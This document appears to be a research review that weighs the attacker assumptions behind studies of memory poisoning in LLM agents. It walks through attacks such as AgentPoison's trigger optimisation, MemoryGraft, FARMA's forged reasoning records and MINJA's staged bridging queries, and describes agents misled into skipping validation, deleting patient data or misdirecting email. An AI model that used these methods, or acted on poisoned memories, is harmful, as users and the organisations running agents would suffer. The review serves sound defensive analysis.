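# How realistic are the attackers assumed in research on agent memory poisoning?

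## How agent memory works and where an attacker could reach it

In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets false or malicious entries into the memory that an AI agent keeps between sessions, so that those entries steer what the agent does later. An agent here is a program in which a large language model reads requests, calls tools such as a mail client or web browser, and acts on the results. The model works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and loses that text when the session ends. Developers therefore add a memory store, a database or set of files that outlasts the session, and software that copies entries back into the context window when they look relevant.

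Memory can let a single piece of hostile text influence an agent long after the text has left the context window. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices forwarded. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the supposed preference may apply it to every later invoice.

How worrying memory poisoning is depends on who could carry it out. Researchers judge an attack or a defence against a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Published threat models for memory poisoning range from an intruder who edits the memory database to a stranger who sends one email, so a success rate measured under one may mean little under another.

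### The life of a memory entry

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies an assistant that monitors an office worker's inbox and calendar, saves what it learns in a memory store, and sends mail on request. In one of the paper's attacks, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant's write path (the steps that turn what an agent sees or does into a stored entry) saves this claim as a memory. Later, the user makes an ordinary request to email that colleague. The assistant searches its store, finds the "new" address and sends the message to the attacker.

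Yang and colleagues express the same cycle in symbols. Before session t begins, the system fetches cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), where Mₜ₋₁ is the memory after the previous session, xₜ is the user's request, and ρ is the search method. It gives the result to the model along with the request. After the session, the memory becomes Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session (request, tool calls, tool results, final answer) and U is whatever the memory system does when it writes. The attacker's text enters once, as part of one session's record, and can affect later sessions only through what U writes to memory and ρ then retrieves.

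U rarely just copies its input. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four events that start a write: an explicit instruction to remember something, a standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's permanent instructions to the model), a summary made when the context window fills up or the session ends, and the agent's decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. With an explicit instruction, the agent stores what the text specifies. In the other cases the model chooses what to store, so the attacker has to supply something it will judge worth keeping.

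The search ρ often uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system then fetches the few entries nearest to the new query. Some agents skip the search. Hermes, an open-source agent that Dash and colleagues tested, loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, regardless of what the user will ask.

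Agents also differ in what they store, which changes how a poisoned entry affects them. Some keep records of past tasks and reuse them as worked examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt such an agent builds as {(q₁, R₁), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q}. The prompt contains the k earlier queries most similar to the new query q, each with the reasoning that answered it, followed by q itself. A poisoned record misleads the model because the model continues the pattern in the examples.

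Other systems store facts about the user. Mem0, an open-source memory system, uses a language model to extract short statements from each session, so the false email becomes something like "the colleague's address is now such-and-such". Extraction can also lose the attacker's text. In same-domain tests by Yang and colleagues, at least part of an untuned payload (the text carrying the attacker's instruction) reached memory in 60.75% of runs with Mem0, compared with more than 97% with each of four other systems.

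The simplest design is a plain file of notes, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted a rule about sharing household data, and OpenClaw appended it to its memory file as "Rule 6", next to the legitimate rules. Mem0 stored the same rule as a database row with a vector, Mem0's graph version stored it as a row linked to names and topics, and A-MEM stored it as a structured note with keywords. All four systems later returned the rule.

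Entries also change while they are in the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory life cycle into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. During storage, a system may merge, compress or discard entries, which can bury a poisoned entry or turn it into a general lesson. An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may then record what it did, creating a second poisoned entry that remains after the first is deleted.

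### Four levels of access

Store access means the attacker can add or change entries in the memory store directly. For the email assistant, someone with write permission on its database would insert a false address for the colleague as a finished entry. The text wouldn't pass through a model that might ignore or rewrite it. Dong and colleagues place AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, in this class. They add that it needs a trigger, a word or phrase in a later query that causes the agent to retrieve the poisoned entry.

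With user access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, as any customer or employee would. For example, a co-worker could falsely tell the office assistant, in his own session, that a colleague's address has changed. If several users share one memory store, the false address can surface when somebody else writes to that colleague, but if each user has a separate store, it affects only the co-worker who entered it. Dong and colleagues assume shared memory, and argue that an attacker could hijack an account where stores are separate. That is possible, but it requires a different and greater level of access, and someone who controls the victim's account can already do a good deal of damage without altering the memory.

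An attacker with content access can only place text in web pages, emails, documents or tool results that the agent may read. In this case, an outsider emails the false address to the worker and waits for the agent to read it. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the model's reasoning. They also exclude shared stores altogether. The attack doesn't need a shared store because the victim's own agent writes the entry into the victim's own store, so per-user memory does not protect against it.

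With link access, the attacker gets the user to click a link that opens the assistant and submits the attacker's text as the user's own prompt, for instance a request to remember the colleague's new address. The attacker needs no account, but the assistant treats the text as coming from the user. This route is easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues sort six representative attacks by the access each requires, such as writing to a corpus or influencing a web page, and none of their categories covers link access.

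Some experiments span more than one level. Chen and colleagues deliver some malicious text through files and some as direct instructions in a session, but they don't say how the attacker would have got into that session. Their averages therefore combine attacks that need only content access with attacks that need something closer to control of the user's own channel.

### Access and knowledge

Two attackers with the same access can have very different chances of success. Torres and colleagues consider insiders and outsiders who only send messages. The insider knows colleagues' names, current projects and how the organisation works, while the outsider relies on company websites and professional networking pages. The insider's knowledge helps because a false address is easier to believe when it is given for a real colleague on a real project.

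Technical knowledge matters at particular steps, including retrieval. An attacker who knows the agent's embedding model can adjust a text until its vector lies close to those of the queries it is meant to answer. Torres and colleagues give their attacker a different embedding model from the agent's, so the attacker can only estimate what the agent will retrieve. The attacker groups a public collection of emails into topics, scores each draft by its average similarity to the emails in the chosen topic, and rewrites it until the score passes a threshold.

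An attacker who knows which language model the agent uses can better predict what it will store in memory and which instructions it will follow. Yang and colleagues tune payloads against one model, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs, and then try the same payloads on three other models. Knowing the existing entries also matters, because when memory already holds legitimate entries, the poisoned one has to outrank them.

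The victim's future queries may be the hardest thing for an attacker to know. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows the general subject of the later query, such as finance or medicine, but not its wording. The attack by Dong and colleagues requires the query to contain a particular term, such as a patient's identification number. That is a fair assumption when the victim has reason to mention the term anyway. It is less fair when the trigger is made of unusual words, because someone has to get them into the victim's query.

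An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the internals of a component such as the language model or the embedding model, and black-box if not. The same label can cover quite different attackers. Zang and colleagues call their whole setting black-box, but in one of its two versions the attacker tunes the text on a local system with the same configuration as the expected victim's. In the other, the attacker has no particular configuration in mind.

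### From exposure to action

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent meets the content, stores it, retrieves it and acts on it. End-to-end success, the share of all attempts that get through the whole sequence, can therefore be written as a product:

P(end-to-end success) = P(content reaches the agent) × P(written | reached) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The bar means "given that". Each level of access fixes some of these factors in advance.

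| Access | Reaches the agent | Written | Retrieved for the victim | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Set to 1: the agent need not read anything | Set to 1 | Open | Open |
| User | Set to 1: the attacker types it in | Open | Open with shared memory; 0 for other users with per-user memory | Open |
| Content | Open in the world; usually set to 1 in experiments | Open | Open | Open |
| Link | Chance that the user clicks | Open | Open | Open |

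The attacker in the content access entry appears to need little, but experiments help by ensuring that the payload reaches the agent. Yang and colleagues append it to a tool result in a session they have chosen, and Chen and colleagues state that they assume the content reaches the agent. Spam filters aside, this is plausible for an assistant that processes every incoming email. For a web page, it ignores the time before a suitable agent visits. Success rates from such experiments are conditional on exposure, so they don't measure the chance that a given attacker succeeds against a given person.

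Something similar happens at retrieval. Dash and colleagues follow each attack with a query related to the subject of the planted entry. This is a sensible way to test whether the entry works, but it doesn't measure how often real users ask such a query. The false address, for example, has no effect unless the office worker writes to that colleague again.

The factors in the product need not be independent, since each is conditional on the ones before it, but multiplying the best values from different experiments is not valid. Zang and colleagues ran four published content-access attacks on four open-source memory systems and found that improving one step can reduce success at another. Tuning a text so that later queries would find it cut the share of payloads that survived writing from 59.4% to 47.3%. They also found a retrieval rate of 93.1% for text placed directly in the store, compared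 with 77.9% for what the memory system wrote from the same text. That 15-point gap gives some idea of how much store access inflates an attack's success at the retrieval step alone, before counting the payloads that never get written.

### What a success rate counts

Papers can measure "attack success rate" at different points in this chain. Dong and colleagues, who developed the MINJA attack, define it as the share of victim queries that the agent answers with the attacker's reasoning. They measure it after a small campaign of 10 or 15 attack queries for each target, rather than after a single attempt. The rate includes cases where those queries produced no poisoned records, so multiplying it by their injection rate would count failed injections twice.

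Dash and colleagues, in their benchmark MPBench, use the same phrase for the share of payloads that end up in memory. They measure the effect on later behaviour separately, counting only the payloads that were stored. For one class of payload, OpenClaw stored 67.89% and then acted on 13.79% of those, or about 9% of all attempts. Yang and colleagues use the phrase for success in the session where the agent first reads the payload, before memory has played any part.

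An attack's reported success rate can double if it counts only the cases in which the agent retrieved the poisoned entry. Lin and colleagues cite an attack called InjecMEM, which succeeds in 76.6% of cases once the entry has been retrieved, but in 35.6% when retrieval must also succeed. They warn that the rates in their comparison are not directly comparable because each study uses its own protocol and denominator. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the stages separately: 84.2% of cases were poisoned, 59.6% of the poisoned cases were exploited, and 50.3% of all cases succeeded from end to end.

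Three narrower terms are safer. The injection rate is the share of attempts that store the intended malicious content in memory. The retrieval rate is the share of later queries that cause the system to fetch the poisoned entry, and end-to-end success is the product above. Even the injection rate depends on a judgement about what counts as intended content. Yang and colleagues count a fragment that keeps part of the payload's meaning, while Dash and colleagues require an entry that encodes the same directive.

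An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is counted per task or per run, where a run is a whole series of tasks. Yang and colleagues tested a memory system called Memora after filling it with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The agent carried out the attacker's objective in 5.32% of the later tasks, which is the relevant figure for a user wondering whether the next request is safe. It did so at least once in 45.16% of runs, which would matter more to an attacker who needs only one misdirected payment.

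## Experiments in which the attacker can write to the memory store

Later papers on memory poisoning regularly cite AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) presented as the first backdoor attack on an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base. A backdoor makes a system misbehave when a particular signal appears and behave normally otherwise. In AgentPoison, the signal is a trigger in the user's query, and a few records that the attacker has planted in the store cause the misbehaviour. The attacker doesn't alter the language model.

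These experiments are good evidence of what an agent does with a bad record, but they don't measure how often an attacker would manage to add one, because the experimenters add the records themselves.

### The powers AgentPoison grants

AgentPoison's attacker can insert a few records into the victim's memory store, knows the internals of its embedding model, and can rely on a later query containing the trigger. Chen, Xiang and colleagues state the first two conditions as assumptions. The third is easier to overlook because the trigger appears only in their definition of the attacker's goal, which is to cause a chosen action whenever a query contains the trigger.

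To choose a good trigger, the attacker also needs a sample of ordinary queries, the target language model's answers to trial queries, and knowledge of where the store's existing records cluster in the embedding space. Someone attacking a research agent could work out most of this from published datasets, but a company's private store would be harder to imitate. Dash and colleagues, by contrast, assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the memory's contents.

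Even in 2024, researchers could study memory poisoning without giving the attacker direct write access to the memory store. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), the attacker has only black-box access to the embedding model and puts malicious text into the agent's prompt or tool results. The agent then saves its own record of the task, and that record poisons the memory.

### How the trigger steers retrieval

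Suppose E is the embedding model, q is a query, and q ⊕ x is the same query with the trigger x inserted. Q is a sample of ordinary queries, and c₁, …, c_N are the centres of the clusters that the existing records form. AgentPoison searches for a trigger that makes L_uni(x) + λ·L_cpt(x) as small as possible, where

L_uni(x) = −(1 / N|Q|) Σₙ Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ x) − cₙ‖

L_cpt(x) = (1 / |Q|) Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖

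and Ē(x) is the average vector of all the queries with the trigger in them. The first term falls as these queries move away from the existing records, and the second falls as they move closer to one another. λ sets the balance between the two.

The result is a small, otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The attacker also puts the trigger into the planted records, so they lie in that region, close to any new query that contains the trigger. A handful of planted records can therefore be enough in a store of thousands, because the search finds almost nothing else nearby. The agent keeps working normally for everyone else because the embeddings of queries without the trigger don't change. When Chen, Xiang and colleagues removed the first term, the retrieval rate for one agent fell from 65.5% to 25.5%.

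The language model must also tend to produce the attacker's chosen action when the planted records are in its prompt, and the query must still read fairly naturally, as judged by a small language model (GPT-2). The search algorithm starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and swaps one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### What happened in the tests

Chen, Xiang and colleagues attacked three agents, each in four versions that combined two language models with two kinds of embedding model. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements and consults 23,000 past driving situations. A question-answering agent searches 10,000 Wikipedia passages, so its store is closer to a reference library than to a memory of its own past. EHRAgent writes code to query electronic health records and reuses earlier solutions as examples. It normally starts with only four examples, and nearly all the rival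 attacks worked against a store that small, so the researchers added 700 more to make the test harder.

The attacker wanted the driving agent to stop suddenly, the question-answering agent to give a wrong or unhelpful answer, and EHRAgent to delete patient data. The records planted for the driving agent all described real situations in which stopping had been correct, with the trigger added so that the agent would come to associate it with stopping. Someone checking those records one by one would find no wrong action.

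| Agent | Planted records | Share of store | Retrieval rate | End-to-end success | Change in normal accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 20 | 0.09% | 78.0–84.4% | 54.7–59.6% | −0.7 to +0.4 |
| Question answering | 4 | 0.04% | 58.4–66.7% | 58.6–72.5% | −4.0 to 0 |
| EHRAgent | 2 | 0.29% | 96.7–100% | 53.7–68.9% | −0.1 to +3.3 |

The ranges cover the four versions of each agent. The paper reports the poisoned share as under 0.1%, but two records in about 700 is nearly three times that. Its retrieval rate counts a query only if every record the agent fetched was planted. Chen, Xiang and colleagues chose this measure because some agents pick the most useful record from those they fetch, and might not choose a single planted one.

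AgentPoison's retrieval rate averaged 81.2%, and its end-to-end success rate averaged 62.6%. The end-to-end rate is the better measure of how often the attack led to harm. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate. A benchmark review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), repeats the higher figure as AgentPoison's attack success rate.

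Even that may be too high for the question-answering agent. Any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as a success, and one version of the agent, running on Llama 3, answered only 47.5% of questions correctly without an attack. The attack's end-to-end success rate against that version was 72.3%, but the agent showed the planted reasoning in only 22.5% of the cases where retrieval had worked, so much of the 72.3% is probably ordinary error. The success columns in the results table are blank for the unattacked agents, so readers can't subtract the errors the agents would have made anyway.

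EHRAgent shows the opposite gap, where an agent can accept a poisoned record and still fail to carry out the harmful action. In one version running on GPT-3.5, the search returned only planted records in 98.9% of tests, and the agent's reasoning reached the deletion in 97.9% of those. But the agent issued the deletion command in only 58.3% of tests.

The paper also claims that the attack works with a single planted record and a single-token trigger, but the tests imposed only one of these limits at a time. The average retrieval rate was 62.0% with one record and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% with 32 records and a one-token trigger.

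### How much the attacker must know about the embedding model

Knowledge of the embedding model seems the easiest of AgentPoison's assumptions to relax. Chen, Xiang and colleagues optimised triggers on one model and tried them on others, including an OpenAI model that outsiders can use only through an API. The triggers generally still worked, and did best when the two models had been trained by similar methods. The researchers' explanation is that text that is unusual for one embedding model will also be unusual for another trained on similar data.

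That condition may make the attack on the driving agent look more effective than it would be in practice. Ordinary embedding models handle this agent's number-heavy records poorly, so the researchers trained their main embedding models for it on its own published data. An outsider wouldn't have equivalent data for a private system. The assumption looks more reasonable for general-purpose agents. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also optimise their triggers on a local substitute for the target's embedding model, and argue that this is realistic because many deployed systems use open-source embedding models. Even an attacker who guesses the embedding model correctly needs permission to insert the records.

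### Getting the trigger into the victim's query

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) re-tested AgentPoison with and without the trigger in the query. At least one planted record was retrieved 100% of the time with the trigger and 25% of the time without it. Gowda treats the lower figure as the result of a faulty test, since the original attack specifies queries that contain the trigger. But 25% is the more relevant figure for judging realism when the attacker can't influence what the victim types. Gowda also notes that putting the trigger into queries requires additional access, such as control of the application's front end or a successful prompt injection.

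Victims are more likely to type some triggers by chance than others. The trigger for the driving agent reads like slightly clumsy safety advice, which might plausibly occur in an instruction to a car. The trigger for EHRAgent is a pair of unrelated words that no clinician would put in a question about a patient.

When the researchers had GPT-3.5 reword the driving agent's trigger while keeping its meaning, the attack's end-to-end success fell only from 56.8% to 49.7%. For EHRAgent, rewording the whole query cut it from 58.3% to 17.0%. Some systems reword queries before searching memory, which could weaken the attack even if it isn't meant as a defence.

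Wang and colleagues suggest several ways to deliver a trigger. The attacker could hide it in a web page or email that the user asks the agent to summarise, choose one that fits the user's habits, or send a query containing it. Hiding it in a document is believable, but an attacker who can do that could also try putting the harmful instruction in the document. Splitting the attack between the memory store and a trigger mainly helps conceal it, because the document then contains only a harmless-looking phrase. An attacker who sends the query harms someone else only if the agent's action reaches beyond the attacker's own session, as deleting records from a shared database would.

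An attacker who can write directly to the store also bypasses the summarising and paraphrasing that many memory systems do before saving. Wang and colleagues point out that this step could drop the trigger or separate it from the harmful content.

### MemoryGraft and the README that runs code

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack meant to work without a trigger or permission to write to the memory store. The attacker plants false records in which an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping validation, supposedly worked well on an earlier task. An agent that looks up similar past tasks should find these records when a user makes a related request, and may copy the shortcut.

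The target was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a documentation file, such as a software project's README, containing a block of code that the agent runs. The code builds a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 harmful ones, then saves it in a location that later sessions use.

Researchers disagree about how to classify Srivastava and He's attack. They state that their attacker cannot edit the memory directly. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) likewise lists the attack as one that works through material the agent takes in. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) groups it with AgentPoison as direct corruption of the store, and calls that level of access "rarely applicable" to deployed agents.

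The attacker starts with only a document, but the attacker's own code then fills the memory store with finished records, which no language model selects or rewords. The attack therefore requires content access and an agent that will run code it finds in documents. An attacker who has both effectively has store access.

Code that can create a memory store can probably also read the user's files or send them somewhere, unless the agent's permissions prevent it. Srivastava and He left out a different experiment partly because they considered it artificial to assume that the attacker could execute arbitrary scripts, but in their main attack the agent also runs the attacker's script. They acknowledge that the attacker must know which files the agent will read, and call the setting "closer to a white-box or semi-white-box" one. Using memory lets the attack last longer and reach more people, because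 the false records remain after someone deletes the README and can influence others who use the same store.

The paper's claims go beyond what it measured. Srivastava and He ran 12 queries on the poisoned store and retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were harmful. Harmful records made up 9% of the store, about a hundred times their share in AgentPoison's driving test, and the harmless records they competed with also came from the attacker's file. Several of the queries asked for an unsafe shortcut, such as getting past failing quality checks or uploading data without approval. Records about unsafe shortcuts are naturally the closest match for such requests, and a user who makes them risks harm even if the memory isn't poisoned.

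The experiment also measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the unsafe patterns, but they don't report how often. AgentPoison's results for EHRAgent suggest that the difference between the retrieval and adoption rates could be large.

### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

Karamchandani and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has write permission and uses it to forge the agent's notes on its own earlier decisions. Their main example is an agent that must validate patient data before importing it into a clinical database. In the forged entries, the attacker claims that another system has already validated data from this source. The agent treats the entries as a record of finished work and imports the data unchecked, even though they contain no instruction to skip anything.

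The attack, called FARMA, begins with three forged entries. In each of ten rounds, the attacker then adds one entry to the store for past reasoning and another to the general memory, for a total of 23. Each added entry cites the growing number of earlier entries as precedent. The attacker cannot watch the agent work or read what it has saved, but knows the format of genuine entries from public documentation and examples.

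Karamchandani and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of agent and model. In each trial they gave the agent the same task twice, first with an empty memory and then after the attack. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully the first time and did what the attacker wanted the second time. This excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway, which AgentPoison's figures don't. The attack on the medical agent succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B). With GPT-4o-mini, it also succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. These last two figures are rough because there were so few trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the shopping agent runs from 34.8% to 61.5%.

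The researchers attribute the difference to what else the agent could see when it decided. A false memory seems to matter most when the agent has nothing to check it against. The medical agent had to choose between importing the data directly and validating (or rejecting) it. The forged entries named the exact data source, and the agent's prompt contained no evidence against them. By contrast, the question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent could see three product listings.

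However, an empty memory is a weak comparison because a working medical agent would have its own records of validating earlier batches, which might come up in the same search and contradict the forged ones. The experiment also can't separate the effect of false precedents from the effect of having any precedents. Karamchandani and colleagues note that their simulated environment lacked the variety of entries that a deployed agent builds up over time.

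FARMA gets past defences partly because the attacker can write to the memory store. The attacker labels each forged entry as written by the agent and verified, so a filter that checks where entries came from lets them through. If the software recorded sources reliably, text from a web page or an email would get a different label, which the person who wrote the text couldn't change. The attacker can also write as many entries as the attack needs. A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for entries that differ from the rest, left the attack's success rate on the medical agent at 100% because the forged entries had become the majority.

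Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, reduced that rate to 0%. SENTINEL depends partly on phrases typical of the forged entries, and when the researchers reworded the attack to avoid those phrases, its main filter gave no significant protection.

### How an attacker could come by store access

Dong and colleagues built their MINJA attack partly because AgentPoison assumes the attacker has direct access to the memory store. Wang and colleagues also object to this assumption, arguing that attackers can usually reach an agent only through a chat window. Defenders of the assumption have proposed several ways an attacker could gain direct access, which differ considerably in what the attacker must already control.

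Chen, Xiang and colleagues mention Wikipedia, where anyone can add malicious text to a page that an agent may later use as a source. This requires no break-in, but it gives the attacker content access only to a public source. This route fits their question-answering agent if the edit stays up until someone copies it into the store. It doesn't fit the driving agent or EHRAgent, whose stores hold past experiences that Wikipedia editors can't add to.

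AgentPoison also suggests that an outside company may host the agent's memory. The attacker would then have to break into that company, work for it, or steal a customer's credentials. An attacker who controlled the whole service could return any record for any query and would not need a trigger. AgentPoison's method makes most sense for an attacker whose stolen credentials only allow adding records.

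Karamchandani and colleagues propose three routes, one of which is a stronger case: a compromised plugin with permission to write to memory. The attacker must control the plugin's code or its supplier, and even without memory access could use the plugin to return false results or collect whatever data the agent sends it. Writing to memory extends the damage to tasks that don't involve the plugin. For instance, a calendar plugin without permission to send email could plant a false address for a colleague, and the assistant might use it weeks later, even after the user had removed the plugin.

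Their second route is a store that several users or agents share. An ordinary user of such a system has only user access, since the agent still decides what to save and the software still records who said it. FARMA's attacker sets the source and trust labels directly, which an ordinary account wouldn't normally allow. The route fits better if the attacker has taken over an agent that can write directly to the shared store. But if that agent is also allowed to import patient data itself, the attacker doesn't need to poison another agent's memory.

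Karamchandani and colleagues support these routes with two disclosures about ChatGPT. In one, researchers got false entries into its memory through content it read. ChatGPT wrote the entries itself, so this case is evidence for content access. In the other, login flaws in plugins gave outsiders write access to a user's context, which is much closer to what FARMA assumes.

The remaining possibility is an insider with access to the database that stores the agent's memories. If that person also administers the clinical database, forging memories gains them little except that the bad import will look like the agent's mistake. Forged memories matter more where different people manage the two databases. A technician who maintains the agent's memory but has no access to patient records could use the agent to get unchecked data into them, and the organisation may guard the memory store far less closely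 than the records.

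## Experiments in which the attacker is an ordinary user

An attacker with no access to the memory store can still add false records to it by getting the agent to write them. Dong and colleagues showed this in 2025 with MINJA, in which the attacker only sends requests and reads the answers. They conclude that any user of an agent could become an attacker, which follows only if the agent keeps one memory for all its users.

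MINJA takes dozens of messages to plant its entries, while *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and MemPoison (Wang and colleagues) each take one. However, InjecMEM requires detailed knowledge of the agent's language model, and MemPoison requires a special trigger in the victim's query, neither of which MINJA needs.

### How MINJA makes the agent write a false record

The main example uses EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent from the AgentPoison tests. Suppose the attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A to get patient B's data. The ideal false record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning and code that look up B. The attacker can't write this record directly, and the agent would not normally produce it, because an ordinary question about A doesn't mention B.

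Dong and colleagues connect the two patients with what they call bridging steps, a line or two of reasoning such as a note that the database now keeps A's data under B's number. The note fits any question about A, whether about weight, prescriptions or hospital costs. The agent's later steps follow sensibly from this false premise.

The attacker gets the agent to write the note in stages:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a short passage claiming that A's data has moved. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, fetches B's data and saves the exchange.
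2. The attacker asks again, leaving out the last piece of the added passage. The agent searches its memory for similar tasks, finds the record it has just saved and follows it.
3. The attacker goes on cutting until only the normal question remains. The agent now saves a plain question about A together with an answer based on B's data.

This last record is the most useful because the agent searches its memory by comparing questions. A victim's question about A will closely resemble the question in this record, but would be a poorer match for one with a strange passage attached.

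The gradual shortening seems to matter less than the false claim. In a test on three pairs of drugs, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of later questions with the full procedure and 82.2% without any shortening. A less careful attacker might therefore do nearly as well.

Dong and colleagues count 10 or 15 attack queries per target, but the attacker submits each one five or six times, shortening the added passage each time. A full campaign therefore takes 60 to 90 messages.

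### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues tested three agents: EHRAgent on two hospital databases, the shopping agent RAP in a simulated web shop, and a question-answering agent they built. For each combination of agent, model and dataset, they chose nine pairs of a victim term and a target, such as two patient numbers. After each campaign they asked 30 new questions containing the victim term, or 10 for the question-answering agent.

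| Agent and model | Dataset | What the attacker changes | Injection rate | Attack success | Range across the nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43.3–76.7% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | The drug | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.7–96.7% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% | 56.7–96.7% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.3–100% |
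| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | The answer | 100% | 68.9% | 40–100% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | The answer | 100% | 68.9% | 30–100% |

Dong and colleagues report average rates of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success, weighting the six combinations equally. Injection is easier because the agent only has to copy reasoning that the attacker has just supplied or that the agent has just saved. Success on the victim's questions varies much more than injection success. Three pairs each gave similar results when rerun, so Dong and colleagues attribute most of the variation to differences between pairs. With only ten test questions per pair, though, a single answer changes the question-answering agent's rate for that pair by ten percentage points.

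The question-answering results are also the least useful for judging harm. The attacker's rule makes the agent move its answer four letters along the alphabet, which turns A, B, C or D into a letter that isn't among the options. The agent will therefore follow an absurd rule it finds in its memory, but a user would see at once that something was wrong. The agent's accuracy on unrelated questions also fell by ten points on average, compared with less than two points for the other agents.

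GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, but it's not obvious that newer ones would be less vulnerable. The shopping agent was more vulnerable with GPT-4o than with GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, followed the false records in at least 90% of the question-answering tests.

### What MINJA still assumes

The only assumption about the system that Dong and colleagues state openly is that its memory is shared. They argue that many agent frameworks pool records because agents work better with more examples, and they cite a ChatGPT setting as a commercial case. Confirming whether commercial products pool memories this way would require checking their documentation.

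The hospital example also depends on who counts as an ordinary user. The paper's appendix describes EHRAgent's user as a clinician. The attack questions ask for patient A's weight, test results and costs, so the attacker must have permission to see A's records, which suggests a member of staff rather than a stranger. Dong and colleagues instead imagine a patient who asks for their own prescription and takes the wrong medicine. A properly built service for patients would limit each patient to their own records, so another patient couldn't ask about A, and the agent couldn't fetch patient B's data in A's session.

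A dishonest employee who misleads colleagues is a more believable attacker. The drug swap suits this attacker better than the patient swap because it could affect anyone who asks about a common drug.

MINJA's attacker must also know the victim term in advance. That is easy when the term is a drug or a type of product, which many users will mention on their own. An outsider would find it harder to learn a patient number.

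In these tests, EHRAgent began with only four legitimate records in memory and the other two agents with none. Simulated users added 30 or 50 harmless queries during the attack. Because EHRAgent saves every version of each attack question, a campaign against one patient can leave about 75 false records in a store of about 130, which is more than half. AgentPoison, by contrast, planted two records among about 700. When Dong and colleagues added more harmless records, the attack's success rate on the patient data fell sharply.

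The agents also kept whole records of their tasks, including the reasoning that carries the false claim. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved every exchange, on the grounds that users can't easily judge the answers. Dong and colleagues' pseudocode, however, saves a record only if the agent has produced the intended false reasoning. An ordinary user could apply that filter only where user feedback decides what the agent stores, but the filter should make little difference because injection rates were above 95%.

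RAP is different because it saves only purchases that the user accepts as correct. In one example, the user asks for a toothbrush and the agent buys dental floss picks, so the attacker would have to approve the wrong purchase. An automatic check against the original request would reject that purchase. In a real shop, the attacker would also place up to 90 orders to poison one product search.

Dash and colleagues conclude more generally that policies that save and retrieve memories eagerly help agents with long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. MINJA's tests used eager policies.

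An ordinary user's attack queries can also be detected. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any query that might carry a risk. On the drug data, GPT-4o caught 121 of 135 attack queries and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones. On the patient data, it caught 123 of 135 but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. It caught 53 of 135 for the shopping agent and 29 of 90 for the question-answering agent, with almost no false alarms.

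Dong and colleagues take these results as evidence that such filters are unreliable. That conclusion is fair for a single message, but MINJA's attacker sends dozens. An operator who noticed a third of them coming from one account would have good reason to look at the rest. Spreading the messages over several accounts would help the attacker but take more effort.

### Would a hijacked account do instead?

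Where each user has a separate memory, Dong and colleagues instead assume that the attacker hijacks an account, which they call far more feasible than getting the system privileges that earlier attacks require. For the same reason, they reject separate memories as a defence.

The comparison with earlier attacks is reasonable, since a stolen password is usually easier to get than write permission on a company's database. But an attacker who hijacked the account of the office worker with the email assistant could immediately search the inbox and send messages in the worker's name. If the product lets users edit their saved memories, the attacker could also enter a false address directly, without bridging steps or shortened prompts.

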